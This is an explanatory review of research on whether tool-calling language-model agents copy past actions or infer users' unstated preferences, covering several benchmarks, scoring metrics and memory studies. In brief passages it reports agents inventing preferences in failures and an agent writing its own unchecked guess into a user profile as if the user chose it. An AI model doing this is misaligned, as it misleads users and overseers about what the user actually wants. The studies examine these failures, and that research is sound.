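# Testing whether language-model agents copy past actions or infer user preferences across sessions

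## Repeating a past choice and inferring a preference

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, does tasks for a user by running other software through tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model to run a function, with a value set for each of the function's parameters, or named settings. In `GetFlights(destination=Paris, flight_class=Economy)`, the function is GetFlights, the parameters are destination and flight_class, and the values are Paris and Economy. Papers often call the value an argument.

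Users rarely give every value a tool call needs, and a request that leaves out a needed value is underspecified. For example, "Book a flight for my trip" gives no destination, date or class, and the function may need all three. The agent can ask for the missing details or guess them. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Tool use with Claude*, gives the example of a weather function that requires a location. When a user types "What's the weather?" without naming a place, Claude Opus will probably ask for one, while Claude Sonnet may fill in New York.

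An agent that has worked for the same person before can also look at what that person chose in the past. A session is one conversation between a user and an agent, and a history is the ordered record of a user's sessions and their tool calls. A developer can put the whole history into the model's input (full-history prompting) or add a memory system, which is software that stores, condenses or retrieves parts of the history for the model to use later. Some memory systems keep extracts close to the original wording and others keep a short profile of the user, so the model may receive "rented a compact car" from one kind and "likes to save money" from the other.

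*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (Yoon, Kim and Kim, 2026), the paper behind the MPT benchmark, gives the example of a user who books a cheap restaurant, visits a free attraction, rents a compact car and then asks for a flight. No earlier session involved flights, so there is no past flight class to look up, but most people would still say the user wants Economy.

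Copying means filling a parameter with a value from an earlier action, without considering why the user chose it. An agent that copies would search this history for a flight class, find none, and either stop or fill in a value that does not belong. Preference abstraction means inferring what the user generally wants from several choices and using that to make a new one. An agent that does this would infer from the three bookings that the user keeps costs down, and would pick Economy because it is the cheapest class on offer.

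Such an agent has described a latent preference, a lasting tendency that the user never states. In *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions*, Moghe, Xia and colleagues (2023) studied the easier case, in which the user states the preference, such as American Airlines for flights and economy seats when flying with them. The agent there has to find and apply the right instruction, but does not have to infer what the user likes.

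### Four ways to copy

An agent can copy past values by several rules, which do not always give the same result. The latest-value rule is to repeat the value from the last call that set the parameter. The most-frequent-value rule is to use the parameter's most common past value. The similar-request rule is to reuse the value chosen for the past request closest to the new one in wording or meaning. The moved-value rule is to copy a value unchanged from a different function into the new call.

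Common ways of giving an agent its history tend to favour these rules. *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate phone apps. It compares its own method with three others, which give the model the latest records, the records most similar to the instruction, or a written profile of the user. The model still decides how to use this material, so none of these three methods is itself a copying rule. But a model that sees only the latest bookings can easily repeat one of them.

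Here is an invented history of five sessions. In each, the agent asked for the missing detail and the user supplied it, so the user chose every value.

| Session | Request | Tool call |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find me dinner near the station | `GetRestaurants(price_range=cheap)` |
| 2 | What can I see on Saturday? | `GetTravel(free_entry=True)` |
| 3 | Order some food to the flat | `GetTakeaway(price_range=cheap)` |
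| 4 | I need a car for the weekend trip | `GetRentalCars(car_type=Compact)` |
| 5 | Find me somewhere for lunch | `GetRestaurants(price_range=cheap)` |

The user now makes two new requests. "Find a restaurant for dinner tonight" omits the price range, and "Book a flight for my trip" omits the class.

| Route | Restaurant: price_range | Flight: flight_class |
|---|---|---|
| Latest value | cheap (session 5) | nothing to copy |
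| Most frequent value | cheap (two out of two) | nothing to copy |
| Most similar request | cheap (session 1, also dinner) | Compact (session 4, also a trip), which is not a flight class |
| Value moved from another function | cheap (session 3) | cheap or Compact, neither of them a flight class |
| Inferred preference for low cost | cheap | Economy |

All five routes give the same result for the restaurant but different results for the flight, where only the inferred preference yields a value the function accepts.

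The copying rules can also give different answers. For example, the user might book an expensive restaurant for a parents' anniversary in a sixth session and then repeat the request for dinner tonight. The latest-value rule now gives "expensive", while the most-frequent-value rule still gives "cheap", by two to one. The similar-request rule probably also gives "cheap", unless the new dinner is another family occasion. A test using this request could distinguish an agent that repeats the latest value from one that counts, but not an agent that counts from one that has understood the user, because both would write "cheap". These tests call the anniversary dinner competing evidence, because it points to an opposing preference, and the five earlier choices supporting evidence. A session in which the user only checked the weather would be unrelated evidence.

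### What a right answer can show

Suppose an agent answers "cheap" to the original restaurant request, which involves no anniversary. It may have copied a past choice by any of the four rules, or it may have inferred that the user is thrifty. Both kinds of agent would always give that answer, so even a thousand such requests would not change the odds between them. Only a request for which copying and inference lead to different values, such as the flight request, can change those odds.

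A right answer is weaker evidence of inference than one might hope, because an agent that finds nothing to copy may still guess. If the choice is between Economy, Premium Economy and Business, a blind guess is right a third of the time. An informed guess does far better. IATA, the airlines' trade association, put business and first class passengers at 5.5% of international travellers in 2025, so a model that knows a little about air travel and nothing about this user has good reason to write Economy. If such a model writes Economy 95% of the time, and a model that has inferred a preference for Economy always does, a right answer favours inference by only 1 to 0.95, which is almost no evidence.

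For a user who books five-star hotels and full-size cars, the inferred answer is Business. A model that knows nothing about the user writes Business at most 5 times in 100, so a right answer favours inference by at least 20 to 1. The percentages for both models are made up, but unusual tastes still distinguish the two models much better than common ones. Running the same requests without the history also helps, because any answers the agent still gets right did not come from the user's past.

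An agent can sometimes fill an unseen parameter by copying a value from a different one. If the history contains `GetRestaurants(number_of_seats=1)` and the new flight request leaves out the number of passengers, the agent can copy the 1 to get `passengers=1` without inferring that the user travels alone. Copying is harder for cost preferences because the functions express low cost with different values, namely `cheap`, `Compact`, `Economy`, or `True` for free entry.

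Even so, a model could take only the latest price, cheap, and translate it into the nearest flight class. This goes slightly beyond copying but falls well short of preference abstraction, since it relies on one choice and involves no description of the user. Making the anniversary dinner the latest price in the history would reveal this shortcut, because the model would then choose Business, while the user's choices overall would still favour Economy.

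### One record, several preferences

So far we have assumed that the user is thrifty, but the bookings do not establish this. Yoon and colleagues print a trace in which a memory system, after bookings for a compact car and a cheap restaurant, records that the user prefers "economical and simple options". That is a reasonable inference, but it combines two preferences, one for economy and one for simplicity. Either could explain the compact car, which is cheap to rent and easy to park, but they would lead to different choices between a cheap flight with two changes and a more expensive direct one.

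The user may also have been travelling for work, under someone else's rules. GSA sets travel policy for US federal employees, and its *Federal Travel Regulation; Common Carrier Transportation* (2022) referred to "the required use of coach class". It allowed premium economy as an exception on flights of more than eight hours to, from or between places outside the continental United States. The federal rules on rental cars, as FindLaw reproduced them, allowed a car other than a compact in listed cases, such as when it cost no more than the least expensive compact.

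An employee under such rules would book coach seats and compact cars whatever their own tastes. On a ten-hour flight abroad, the rules allowed Premium Economy, while a thrifty traveler would still choose Economy. On a holiday, the same employee might pay for Business. The free attraction is harder to explain this way, since employers do not usually have a policy on museums, but a single free museum is weak evidence.

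Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer what an agent wants from what it does. It represents wants as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, but several reward functions may lead to the same behaviour (*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, 2024). Armstrong and Mindermann go further in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) and argue that nobody can infer a person's reward function from behaviour without assumptions about how that person turns wants into actions. For example, a user who always taps the first item on a list that the app sorts by price, from lowest to highest, makes the same bookings as a user who is careful with money. Observing more of the user's choices may not distinguish between the two explanations.

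Xu, Yang and colleagues encounter a version of this problem with simulated household robots in *Inferring the Unspoken*. Each demonstration a robot sees may contain several regularities, and only the new instruction determines which one matters.

To score an agent, a benchmark needs a gold answer, the response it counts as correct. Choosing that answer requires assumptions about which preference the user's history expresses and which value that preference calls for. For the second assumption, Yoon and colleagues use a fixed table, in which low cost means Economy on a flight. They also asked 19 people to sort values such as a cheap restaurant or free entry under low cost, high cost or neither, and the answers agreed with the table in 89.7% of cases. This is decent evidence that a compact car is a low-cost choice, but not that a particular user rented one to save money. An agent that suspected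 a business trip and asked who was paying would miss the gold answer, though it is not obvious that its response should count as wrong.

### Scoring a call

Suppose the gold call is `GetFlights(origin=London, destination=Paris, flight_class=Economy)`. The user named both cities and left out the class, and the agent wrote Business. Exact match asks whether the whole call is right and gives 0. The F1 score gives part marks. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it gave. The agent filled in three values and got two of them right, out of three in the gold call, so both are 2/3:

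F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = (2 × 2/3 × 2/3) / (2/3 + 2/3) = 2/3, or about 0.67

If the agent had left the class blank, its precision would have risen to 1 and its F1 to 0.8. In both cases, it scores only by copying two city names from the request and fails on the one value that depended on knowing the user. An F1 computed only over the values the request omitted would be 0 either way, so the score depends heavily on which values are included.

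F1 can also be high for an agent that always acts. In the phone data that Zhang and colleagues used, making a suggestion to the user was correct in 68% of situations. A program that makes a suggestion every time therefore has a precision of 0.68, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.81, without using any information about the user. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UserToolBench*, point out that exact match can penalise an answer that suits the user just as well as the benchmark's only reference answer. For example, if low cost covers both one-star and two-star hotels but the reference lists only one star, an agent that picks two stars scores zero even though its choice fits the user's preference.

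None of these scores shows which step failed. To find out, researchers use an oracle control, a test condition that gives the model information it would normally have to find or infer. In the flight example, they could show the agent only the restaurant, attraction and car bookings and hide the rest of a long history, or they could tell it that the user prefers low cost. If the agent writes Business with the full history but Economy with only the relevant bookings, it had trouble finding the evidence. If it writes Economy only after being told the preference, it had trouble inferring it. If it still writes Business after being told, it cannot apply the preference.

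*HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes both kinds of control. Its stronger control gives the model the required action as well as the user's habit, which leaves the model little to work out. Xu and colleagues give their robots only the true preference, which more cleanly separates inferring a preference from planning with it. "True" here means true according to the benchmark. If the user in the example was actually following an employer's rules, telling the agent that the user prefers low prices would raise its score but give it a false belief about the user.

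## How strongly agents repeat past actions, and when repetition works

Language models learn from examples in their input, an ability known as few-shot learning. A model that sees three questions answered in one word will usually answer the fourth in one word too. An agent's input also includes examples from its own earlier actions, some of which were mistakes. Two studies published in 2026 measured how strongly agents imitate these actions. The agents navigated mazes, queried patient records and planned the paths of cars. None of these tasks involved a user whose preferences the agents could infer, so the results measure the tendency to copy and leave open whether the same models could do so.

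### Inertia within a task

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, call a model's tendency to imitate its own previous replies conversational inertia. They examined attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token (a word or piece of a word) contributes to the next one. For each token of a new reply, the model put unusually high weight on tokens near the same position in earlier replies. For the tenth token, for example, these were tokens around the tenth position. The high weights form a diagonal line on a grid with the new reply along one side and an old reply along the other. As the conversation grew, the share of attention on the agent's own replies rose steadily, while the share on incoming observations stayed about the same.

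The diagonal does not by itself show how the agent behaves. Replies in a fixed format could produce some of it, since the word "Action" would fall at roughly the same place each time, and Wan and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the diagonal causes bad decisions. Their maze experiment tests behaviour more directly. They started the agent at the same spot with the same goal and varied only the record of its previous four moves. One record went left, left, up, up, and the other looped right, left, right, left. An agent that saw only its latest six rounds scored 3.1 after the looping record. The four bad moves were out of its view after six more steps, but by then it had added bad moves of its own. Another version, which let the history grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest round, scored 32.8 from the same start. The two records also showed the agent different walls,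 so imitation may not explain the whole effect.

Qwen3-8B repeated its last action on 22% of steps in the maze and 28% in a crafting game. Llama 3.1 8B did so on 17% and 6% of steps, respectively. Some of these repeats were surely correct, such as continuing forward along a straight corridor.

To reduce inertia, the researchers had the model propose two actions at each step, one after reading the full history and one after reading only the recent rounds. The agent carried out the full-history action, and the result went into both histories, so both proposals were always for the same state. The researchers treated the short-history action as the better one without checking which would have worked. They skipped pairs in which the two actions agreed and sampled only after at least 20 steps.

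They call the training method Context Preference Learning. It uses direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model so that it favours one response over another:

margin = log[π(short) / π_ref(short)] − log[π(long) / π_ref(long)]

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

Here π(short) is the probability that the model in training gives to the short-history action, π_ref is the same probability in the original model, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant set to 0.01. For both probabilities, the model is given only the short history. The loss falls as the model in training becomes more likely to choose the short-history action. Training used 8,000 pairs and changed 0.4% of the parameters.

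The weak point is the assumption that the short-history action is better. A longer history also holds more information, which might lead the agent to a different and better action. The evidence for the assumption is average scores in eight environments: the maze, household chores, online shopping, crafting, a frozen lake with holes, Hangman, 2048 and a sliding-car puzzle.

| History the agent sees | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, trained | GPT-4o-mini |
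|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 59.0 | 48.3 | 47.9 | 64.6 |
| Latest 6 rounds | 64.9 | 67.4 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Up to 12 rounds, then cut to 1 | 68.9 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 59.8 | 71.1 |
| Same cut, plus a written summary | 68.8 | 70.8 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 67.5 |

Both 8B models scored about ten points lower with the full history than with a six-round window. GPT-4o-mini lost only 1.4 points on average, and it did better with the full history in the shopping and household environments. The training raised Qwen's scores by two to five points but barely changed Llama's, which Wan and colleagues attribute to Llama's weaker initial inertia. All three models were far from the strongest available by December 2026, and since the results varied among them, newer models may not show the same effect.

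The researchers ran a specialised model, Tongyi Deep Researcher, twice on 128 questions from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. They tested only the method of cutting history, not the training. Letting the history grow to twelve rounds and then cutting it to six gave 29.3% correct, while always keeping the latest nine gave 23.4%, each with a standard error of 1.5 points. The average history length was the same, so length alone cannot explain the gap. Cutting to zero rounds gave only 25.0%, so the agent needed some of its history.

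In another comparison, close to the similar-request rule for copying, the researchers showed the agent what it had done in the two past situations most like the current one. The agent averaged 62.5 across the eight environments, compared with 67.1 for keeping recent rounds at the same average length.

### Following stored experience

Many agents also keep records from one task to the next. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up the stored tasks most similar to a new one and use their past actions on those tasks as demonstrations. After acting, the agents may store the result. The study first circulated in 2025 and appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026. Most of its experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

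The researchers measured how similar each new task was to the retrieved ones, and how similar the resulting actions were. For EHRAgent, which writes code to answer questions about patient records, they compared questions using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and code using a plagiarism detector. For AgentDriver, which plans a car's path for the next few seconds, they used the distance between driving situations and a score for the paths that falls from 1 towards 0 as two paths move apart. For a third agent, which identifies attacks in network traffic from a dataset called CIC-IoT, they averaged the relative differences between the features of data packets to compare inputs, and used embeddings to compare outputs.

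As the memory grew, the running averages of input and output similarity rose together for all three agents. AgentDriver showed the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Xiong and colleagues call this the experience-following property.

This correlation alone is weaker evidence of imitation than it looks, because similar tasks often have similar right answers. Two nearly identical traffic situations call for nearly identical paths, and a competent driver with no memory would produce them. A better test is to change what the memory contains while keeping the tasks the same. The published success rates below come from Ida (2026), in *最先端NLP勉強会2026*, a slide presentation on the paper for a Japanese reading group. They include a fourth agent, RegAgent, which predicts the output of a hidden linear function.

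| What the agent adds to memory | RegAgent | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.5 | 16.8 | 40.1 | 71.5 |
| Every task | 55.5 | 13.1 | 32.3 | 59.9 |
| Only results close to the known answer | 71.0 | 38.5 | 51.0 | 85.4 |

All four agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing, and better when they stored only good results. This is hard to explain unless the agents relied heavily on their records, good and bad alike. RegAgent's success rate also rose at each step, from 63.2% to 71.0%, as the maximum error allowed in stored predictions was lowered from 1.6 to 1.4, 1.2 and then 1.0.

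The decline under indiscriminate storage comes from error propagation. An agent retrieves a flawed record, imitates it and stores the new flawed result, which it may retrieve later. To isolate this effect in AgentDriver, Xiong and colleagues kept the retrieved tasks the same but replaced the agent's own stored paths with reference paths. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored everything, the gap between using reference paths and using its own widened over time. With strict selection the gap closed, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the reference paths. Ida suggests that the human reference paths may not have been optimal.

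*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from error reproduction, in which an agent writes a new general lesson influenced by an old error. An assistant could do the same with a user profile. Suppose it guesses Economy with no evidence, books it, and later summarises its log as "prefers economy". The profile now appears to reflect the user's own choice, and the next booking will seem to confirm it. So a history of values the user supplied is much better evidence of their preferences than a history of the agent's unchecked guesses.

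A correct record can also mislead an agent. Xiong and colleagues use the term "misaligned experience replay" for an action that seems correct for its own task but is a poor example for similar tasks. The expensive anniversary dinner is an example, since the booking suited that night but was a bad guide to the following Tuesday. No check at the time of storage would catch this problem. They therefore tracked how later tasks went when the agent used each record, and deleted records with poor average results after at least five uses. With strict selection, this raised EHRAgent from 38.7% to 42.1% and the CIC-IoT agent from 85.4% to 89.6%, while AgentDriver barely changed and RegAgent fell by about a point. Ida objects that the experiments do not show whether a failure began with retrieving the wrong record or with misusing a suitable one.

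### When repeating is the right policy

Repeating past actions can still be the right choice. If six apps can order a cappuccino and a user always picks the same one, an agent only has to remember which app. It doesn't need to know why the user picks it, and there may be no reason it could discover.

Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, a paper from June 2026, built an agent around such cases. It chooses among skills, their word for external tools, in three steps:

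1. The language model assigns the request to one of ten domains, such as travel or finance. Each domain has six skills.
2. A small program on the user's own device picks one of the six from that user's record.
3. The language model answers a single question, whether the request names a skill. If it does, the agent uses that skill. Otherwise it uses the program's choice.

The user's feedback then shows whether the choice was right. In its simplest form, the program divides each skill's successes by its attempts and picks the skill with the highest rate. Unlike the most-frequent-value rule, this gives a low score to a skill the agent used often but wrongly.

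The more elaborate form treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which an agent must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs and can learn about one only by passing up the others. It gives each skill the score

s = θ·φ + α√(φᵀA⁻¹φ)

where φ is a list of numbers describing the request, the skill and the domain, θ holds the weights learned so far, and A accumulates the cases in which the agent tried the skill. The first term estimates how likely the skill is to be right. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as the agent gains experience with the skill, and α sets its size.

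Gan and colleagues simulated 50 users with 500 requests each, and repeated the simulation three times. In 90% of requests the user named no skill. In the rest, the user named one other than their favourite. Under "one-hot" preferences, each user had one fixed favourite per domain. Under "soft" preferences, the right answer to each request was a fresh random draw from the user's own set of probabilities, which usually favoured one or two of the six skills. Regret is the number of wrong choices in the 500 requests, and test accuracy is the share of right choices on 50 further requests, after learning had stopped. These are the results with GPT-5.2, the strongest of the three models tested:

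| Agent | One-hot: regret | One-hot: accuracy | Soft: regret | Soft: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no history | 376 | 24.3% | 376 | 24.8% |
| Model, shown last five successes | 372 | 25.4% | 374 | 25.2% |
| Model, shown all success counts | 209 | 64.8% | 316 | 38.6% |
| Model, shown the bandit's estimates | 266 | 53.1% | 327 | 35.0% |
| Success rates alone | 162 | 73.6% | 327 | 34.0% |
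| Bandit alone | 137 | 81.0% | 279 | 40.3% |
| Success rates, model handles named skills | 107 | 86.8% | 287 | 43.0% |
| Bandit, model handles named skills | 122 | 86.9% | 257 | 47.3% |

The low accuracy under soft preferences is partly unavoidable. If a user wants one app 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and the request gives no clue which, the agent's best policy is to repeat the more common choice, which is right 60% of the time. An agent that picks each app as often as the user does, at random, is right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

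Gan and colleagues also offer a theorem to support their design. It models the combined agent as a mixture, P′ = (1 − λ)h + λP, where h is the local program's distribution over skills, P is the language model's, and λ is the share of requests that name a skill. If h converges to the user's true proportions, the mixture's error rate eventually gets closer than the language model's to the error rate of an agent that chooses skills in those proportions. In the example above, that agent is right 52% of the time, so the theorem uses a benchmark that simple repetition beats.

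With fixed favourites, counting successes led to fewer mistakes than the bandit (107 against 122). The same was true with DeepSeek-V4-Flash (103 against 119) and Qwen3-30B (126 against 136), although the paper describes the bandit version's regret as the lowest throughout. A bandit uses some requests to try alternatives, which is wasteful once the habit is clear.

Under soft preferences that exploration helps, because a program that counts successes and always picks the app with the highest success rate can get stuck on the wrong one. Suppose it tries each of the two apps from the example once. There is a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance that the favourite fails and the other succeeds. The favourite's success rate is then zero, while the other app's rate can fall but never reach zero, so the program never tries the favourite again.

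In the rows where the language model chose for itself, it seems to repeat past actions too little, in contrast to the studies of imitation. When shown the last five successful choices, GPT-5.2 did barely better than with no history, even when the user had a single fixed favourite. Gan and colleagues put the bandit's estimates into Qwen3-30B's prompt in four different wordings, and the model departed from the top-rated skill on 61% to 87% of the requests that named no skill. It still departed on 69% when instructed to follow the ranking without exception. It was right 41% to 46% of the time when it followed the ranking, compared with 12% to 17% when it did not.

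Some of the models' apparent failures to follow a user's habits may have been reasonable choices. The travel domain includes a flight search service, a source of Airbnb listings and a directory of webcams, and one of its standard requests asks for round-trip flights from New York to Tokyo. The simulation assigned favourites at random, regardless of what each request needed. If a user's travel favourite was the webcam directory, that was also the gold answer to the flight request, and a model that chose the flight search would count as wrong. The cappuccino argument assumes that every option can fulfil the request, which is false for many of these requests, so language models probably handle habits better than the table suggests.

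A further test supports this reading. Gan and colleagues replaced some of the standard requests with ones that described what the right skill does without naming it. With Qwen3-30B and soft preferences, accuracy changed as follows:

| Share of standard requests with a description | Model, no history | Bandit, model handles named skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 45.6% |
| One third | 48.6% | 50.8% |
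| Two thirds | 70.4% | 55.6% |
| All | 93.4% | 62.5% |

Once most requests indicated what the user needed, reading the request mattered more than the record of past choices. The combined agent could not make full use of these requests because its language model checked them only for names. If a user asked for "somewhere special for my parents' anniversary", the agent would choose the usual cheap restaurant.

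Relying on frequency also fails when tastes change. In another run, every user received new preferences after 250 requests. The accuracy of the success-rate version fell from 42.2% to 29.6% because it still gave weight to old successes. The bandit version's accuracy fell only from 45.6% to 41.6% because its uncertainty bonus made it try the alternatives again when the old favourites began to fail. Both versions need feedback after each choice, which real users often do not give.

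The simulation drew each user's favourites in the ten domains independently at random, so it contained no broader preferences for an agent to infer. Choices in shopping carried no information about choices in travel, and an agent that understood people perfectly would have had no advantage over one that only counted past choices. Gan and colleagues tested two methods in which a language model writes a description of the user or a set of lessons from past choices. The methods scored 23.5% and 23.1%, no better than the model with no history. That is a fair result for arbitrary favourites, which a prose description stores badly, but it has little bearing on the thrifty user in the flight example, whose choices may well share a cause.

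## APOLLO and Mem2ActBench: tests where the answer is already in the history

Unlike Gan and colleagues' simulation, most benchmarks for personalised tool calling give their users general preferences. But many also include the value the agent needs in its input, so an agent can score well by finding and copying it.

### Instructions, profiles and past tools

In NLSI, the 2023 dataset of standing instructions, the value the agent needs is written in an instruction. Moghe and colleagues built the dataset from existing dialogues between users and booking assistants. If a user had asked for American Airlines late in a dialogue, they cut that part and rewrote it as an instruction. The agent saw about ten instructions, of which two applied on average, and had to produce the right calls. GPT-4 got at most 46.0% of the examples exactly right. An oracle control that supplied only the relevant instructions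 raised this to 58.5%, so GPT-4 often failed even when it didn't have to infer a preference or find the relevant instructions. It did worst on requests that needed linked calls, such as a hotel search whenever the user books an event, getting 30.9% right under the oracle control.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing and Benchmarking Personalized Tool Invocation for LLMs*, gave the agent a user profile instead. Their benchmark, PTBench, has 1,083 requests. Some leave out details such as a delivery address, but the paper defines these missing values as ones in the profile, so the agent only has to look them up. The agent also has to choose one of three platforms, such as competing shopping sites, using a log of the user's past actions on them. The right platform depends on traits the agent cannot see, such as how much the user cares about price. The agent could infer these traits,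 but because the log names the platforms, it could also pick the one that appears most often.

GPT-4-turbo chose the right platform 54.8% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. But the log made little difference to the overall score when Huang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on different parts of the profile. The version with the whole profile got 26.8% of answers fully right, versus 24.9% without the log and 16.1% without basic facts such as occupation and location.

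Copying is harder in PEToolBench, which Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *PEToolLLM*. Each of its 12,000 examples includes a history of the user's tool calls, but the correct tool for the new request never appears in that history. Several tools can fulfill the request, and the agent must pick the one whose other features resemble those of the user's past tools. For example, someone who has used academic tools might prefer a search engine that works with Google Scholar. The researchers used embeddings of the tools' descriptions to decide which tools a user would like, so an agent could succeed by matching descriptions without forming a broader view of the user.

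GPT-4o picked the correct tool in 53.7% of cases when the history held only preferred tools, and in 33.6% when the history began with tools the user liked less and ended with preferred ones. Language models without special training did better with no history than with this mixed one, so the older choices seem to have misled them.

Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, studied conversation without tools. Their benchmark, PrefEval, has 1,000 pairs, each made up of a preference and a later question. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it outright, reveals it by choosing among options, or mentions it in passing during a longer chat. The researchers wrote the questions so that a generic answer would usually violate the preference, which makes a lucky guess unlikely. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

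After ten turns of conversation, most models followed even a stated preference less than 10% of the time. But on questions about restaurants for travellers, a one-sentence reminder to consider the user's preferences raised that rate from 7% to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 50% to 98% for o1-preview. Both models could find and apply the preference, but often did not without the reminder. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot work out what a user wants.

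Yoon and colleagues argue that earlier tests reduce personalised tool calling to a search problem. This is fair for NLSI and for the profile values in PTBench, but too strong for PEToolBench, whose target tools they themselves list as unseen.

### APOLLO: one relevant session among many

*Towards Preference Following in Tool Calling Language Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, July 2026) introduces APOLLO, a benchmark of 2,192 samples that covers 20 invented users and 15 tools for commuting, travel, entertainment and food. In each sample, exactly one past session reveals the relevant preference. The researchers placed that session at random among sessions on other subjects, such as homework and exchange rates, and varied the total length of the history from 2,000 to 12,000 tokens. GPT-4.1 generated most of the preferences, sessions and requests, and people checked and corrected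 them.

Paying for a flight is a typical case:

1. A user asks the agent to book a flight to New York. In the explicit version, the user adds that they usually pay for flights by credit card. In the implicit version, the agent offers a credit card, PayPal or Apple Pay, and the user picks the card.
2. The agent books the flight, and the history records a call to `book_flight` with `payment_method=credit_card`.
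3. Some sessions later, the user asks for a ticket to Orlando (a reactive query), or a calendar reminder to book one appears (a proactive query). Neither mentions payment.
4. The agent searches for flights and calls `book_flight` again. The gold call contains `payment_method=credit_card`.

An agent counts as accurate only if its whole sequence of calls matches the gold sequence. An agent that searches correctly but pays with PayPal has an accuracy of 0. Its F1 is 0.5, because Chen and colleagues compute F1 over calls and one of the two calls matches. They also instructed agents not to ask the user further questions, so an agent that asks the user how they want to pay fails too.

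| Accuracy (%) by input length | 2k tokens | 4k | 8k | 12k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.8 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.1 | 40.5 | 37.4 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 46.5 | 47.3 | 45.6 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.2 | 41.8 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with reasoning | 41.8 | 35.5 | 27.3 | 27.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 38.6 | 29.8 | 26.2 | 24.2 |

All of these models did worse with the longest histories than with the shortest, though GPT-4o lost only about 8 points and Qwen2.5-72B lost 33. None of them was among the strongest available by December 2026.

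GPT-4o's accuracy depended more on how the user expressed the preference than on the length of the history. Averaged over all lengths, it was right 76.7% of the time for explicit preferences and 31.6% for implicit ones. "Implicit" in APOLLO often means only that the user is less direct, so the gap is not clear evidence that GPT-4o failed at inference. One user says that tea makes them sleepy, that juice is not enough during coding sprints and that coffee usually keeps them on track. Another, also listed as implicit, says "I enjoy drama movies". The sessions also record the agent's tool calls, as in the flight example. An agent that copied its values from those calls should have done about equally well on both kinds of preference, so GPT-4o probably relied more on what the user had said.

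Chen and colleagues sorted by hand 50 failures from each of four models, all on inputs of 8,000 tokens. In 48% of GPT-4o's failures, it made up a preference. In another 34%, it did not recognise that the user's preferences mattered, or claimed not to know them. Only 8% were other mistakes, such as getting the date wrong or choosing the wrong tool. So GPT-4o usually failed because it did not use a preference that was in the history, rather than because it copied too much.

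GPT-4o also did worse when the relevant session came late in the history. In histories of ten sessions, it was right 54% of the time when that session came third and 20% when it came ninth. An agent inclined to repeat its latest actions should have done better with the later session. Chen and colleagues suggest that a preference close to the new request competes with it for the model's attention, but they did not test this explanation.

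They also tried four ways of helping the agent use its history. The largest gains came from a memory system that summarised the preferences in each session, which raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 7.4 points at 2,000 tokens and 13.3 points at 8,000. Retrieving the three sessions most similar to the request added 4.5 points on average, and a reminder like the one in PrefEval added only 1.5. Reflexion added 7.6, but it gave the model a second attempt after a failure, which requires someone to know that the first attempt was wrong. A real user might not discover the mistake until later.

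The best result came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a reward of 1 for a fully correct sequence of calls and 0 for anything else. They trained it on 15 users with inputs of 4,000 tokens and tested it on the other five. Accuracy at that length rose from 44.4% to 74.2%, and the trained model still reached 70.7% at 12,000 tokens. The gain carried over to new users and longer histories, but the tools were the same, and copying earns the full reward wherever the gold value is already in the history. The model may mainly have learned to find and reuse values.

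### What copying could score on APOLLO

Chen and colleagues annotated some gold calls by hand and extracted others automatically from the history. If a program can extract a value from the history, an agent can copy it from there. This does not apply to every item, however:

| Request | What the history shows | What the new call needs | Does copying work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | `payment_method=credit_card` | The same value | Yes |
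| Order a drink | The user prefers coffee | The ID of a coffee on the current list | Only after matching the word "coffee" |
| Get to an address | The user takes a ride if it rains or the trip is over 2.5 km, and otherwise cycles | A choice that suits today's weather and distance | No, but the user stated the rule |

To order a drink, the agent first calls a search tool, which returns a list of drink IDs, such as BE813 for coffee and BE588 for juice. An ID copied from an old order might not be on the list, so the agent has to choose among new options. But the list includes the drink the user named, so the agent can find it by matching one word.

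The task would require inference if coffee had sold out, because the agent would need to know why the user had chosen it to pick a substitute. A user who drinks coffee to stay alert while coding would presumably take an energy drink over a hot chocolate, while someone who likes the taste might not.

The commuting request is the hardest to solve by copying. The user may have taken a ride last time because it was raining, and today may be dry. The agent has to check the current weather and the distance, then apply the user's rule to them. But where the user spelled out the rule, this is the same task as following a standing instruction in NLSI.

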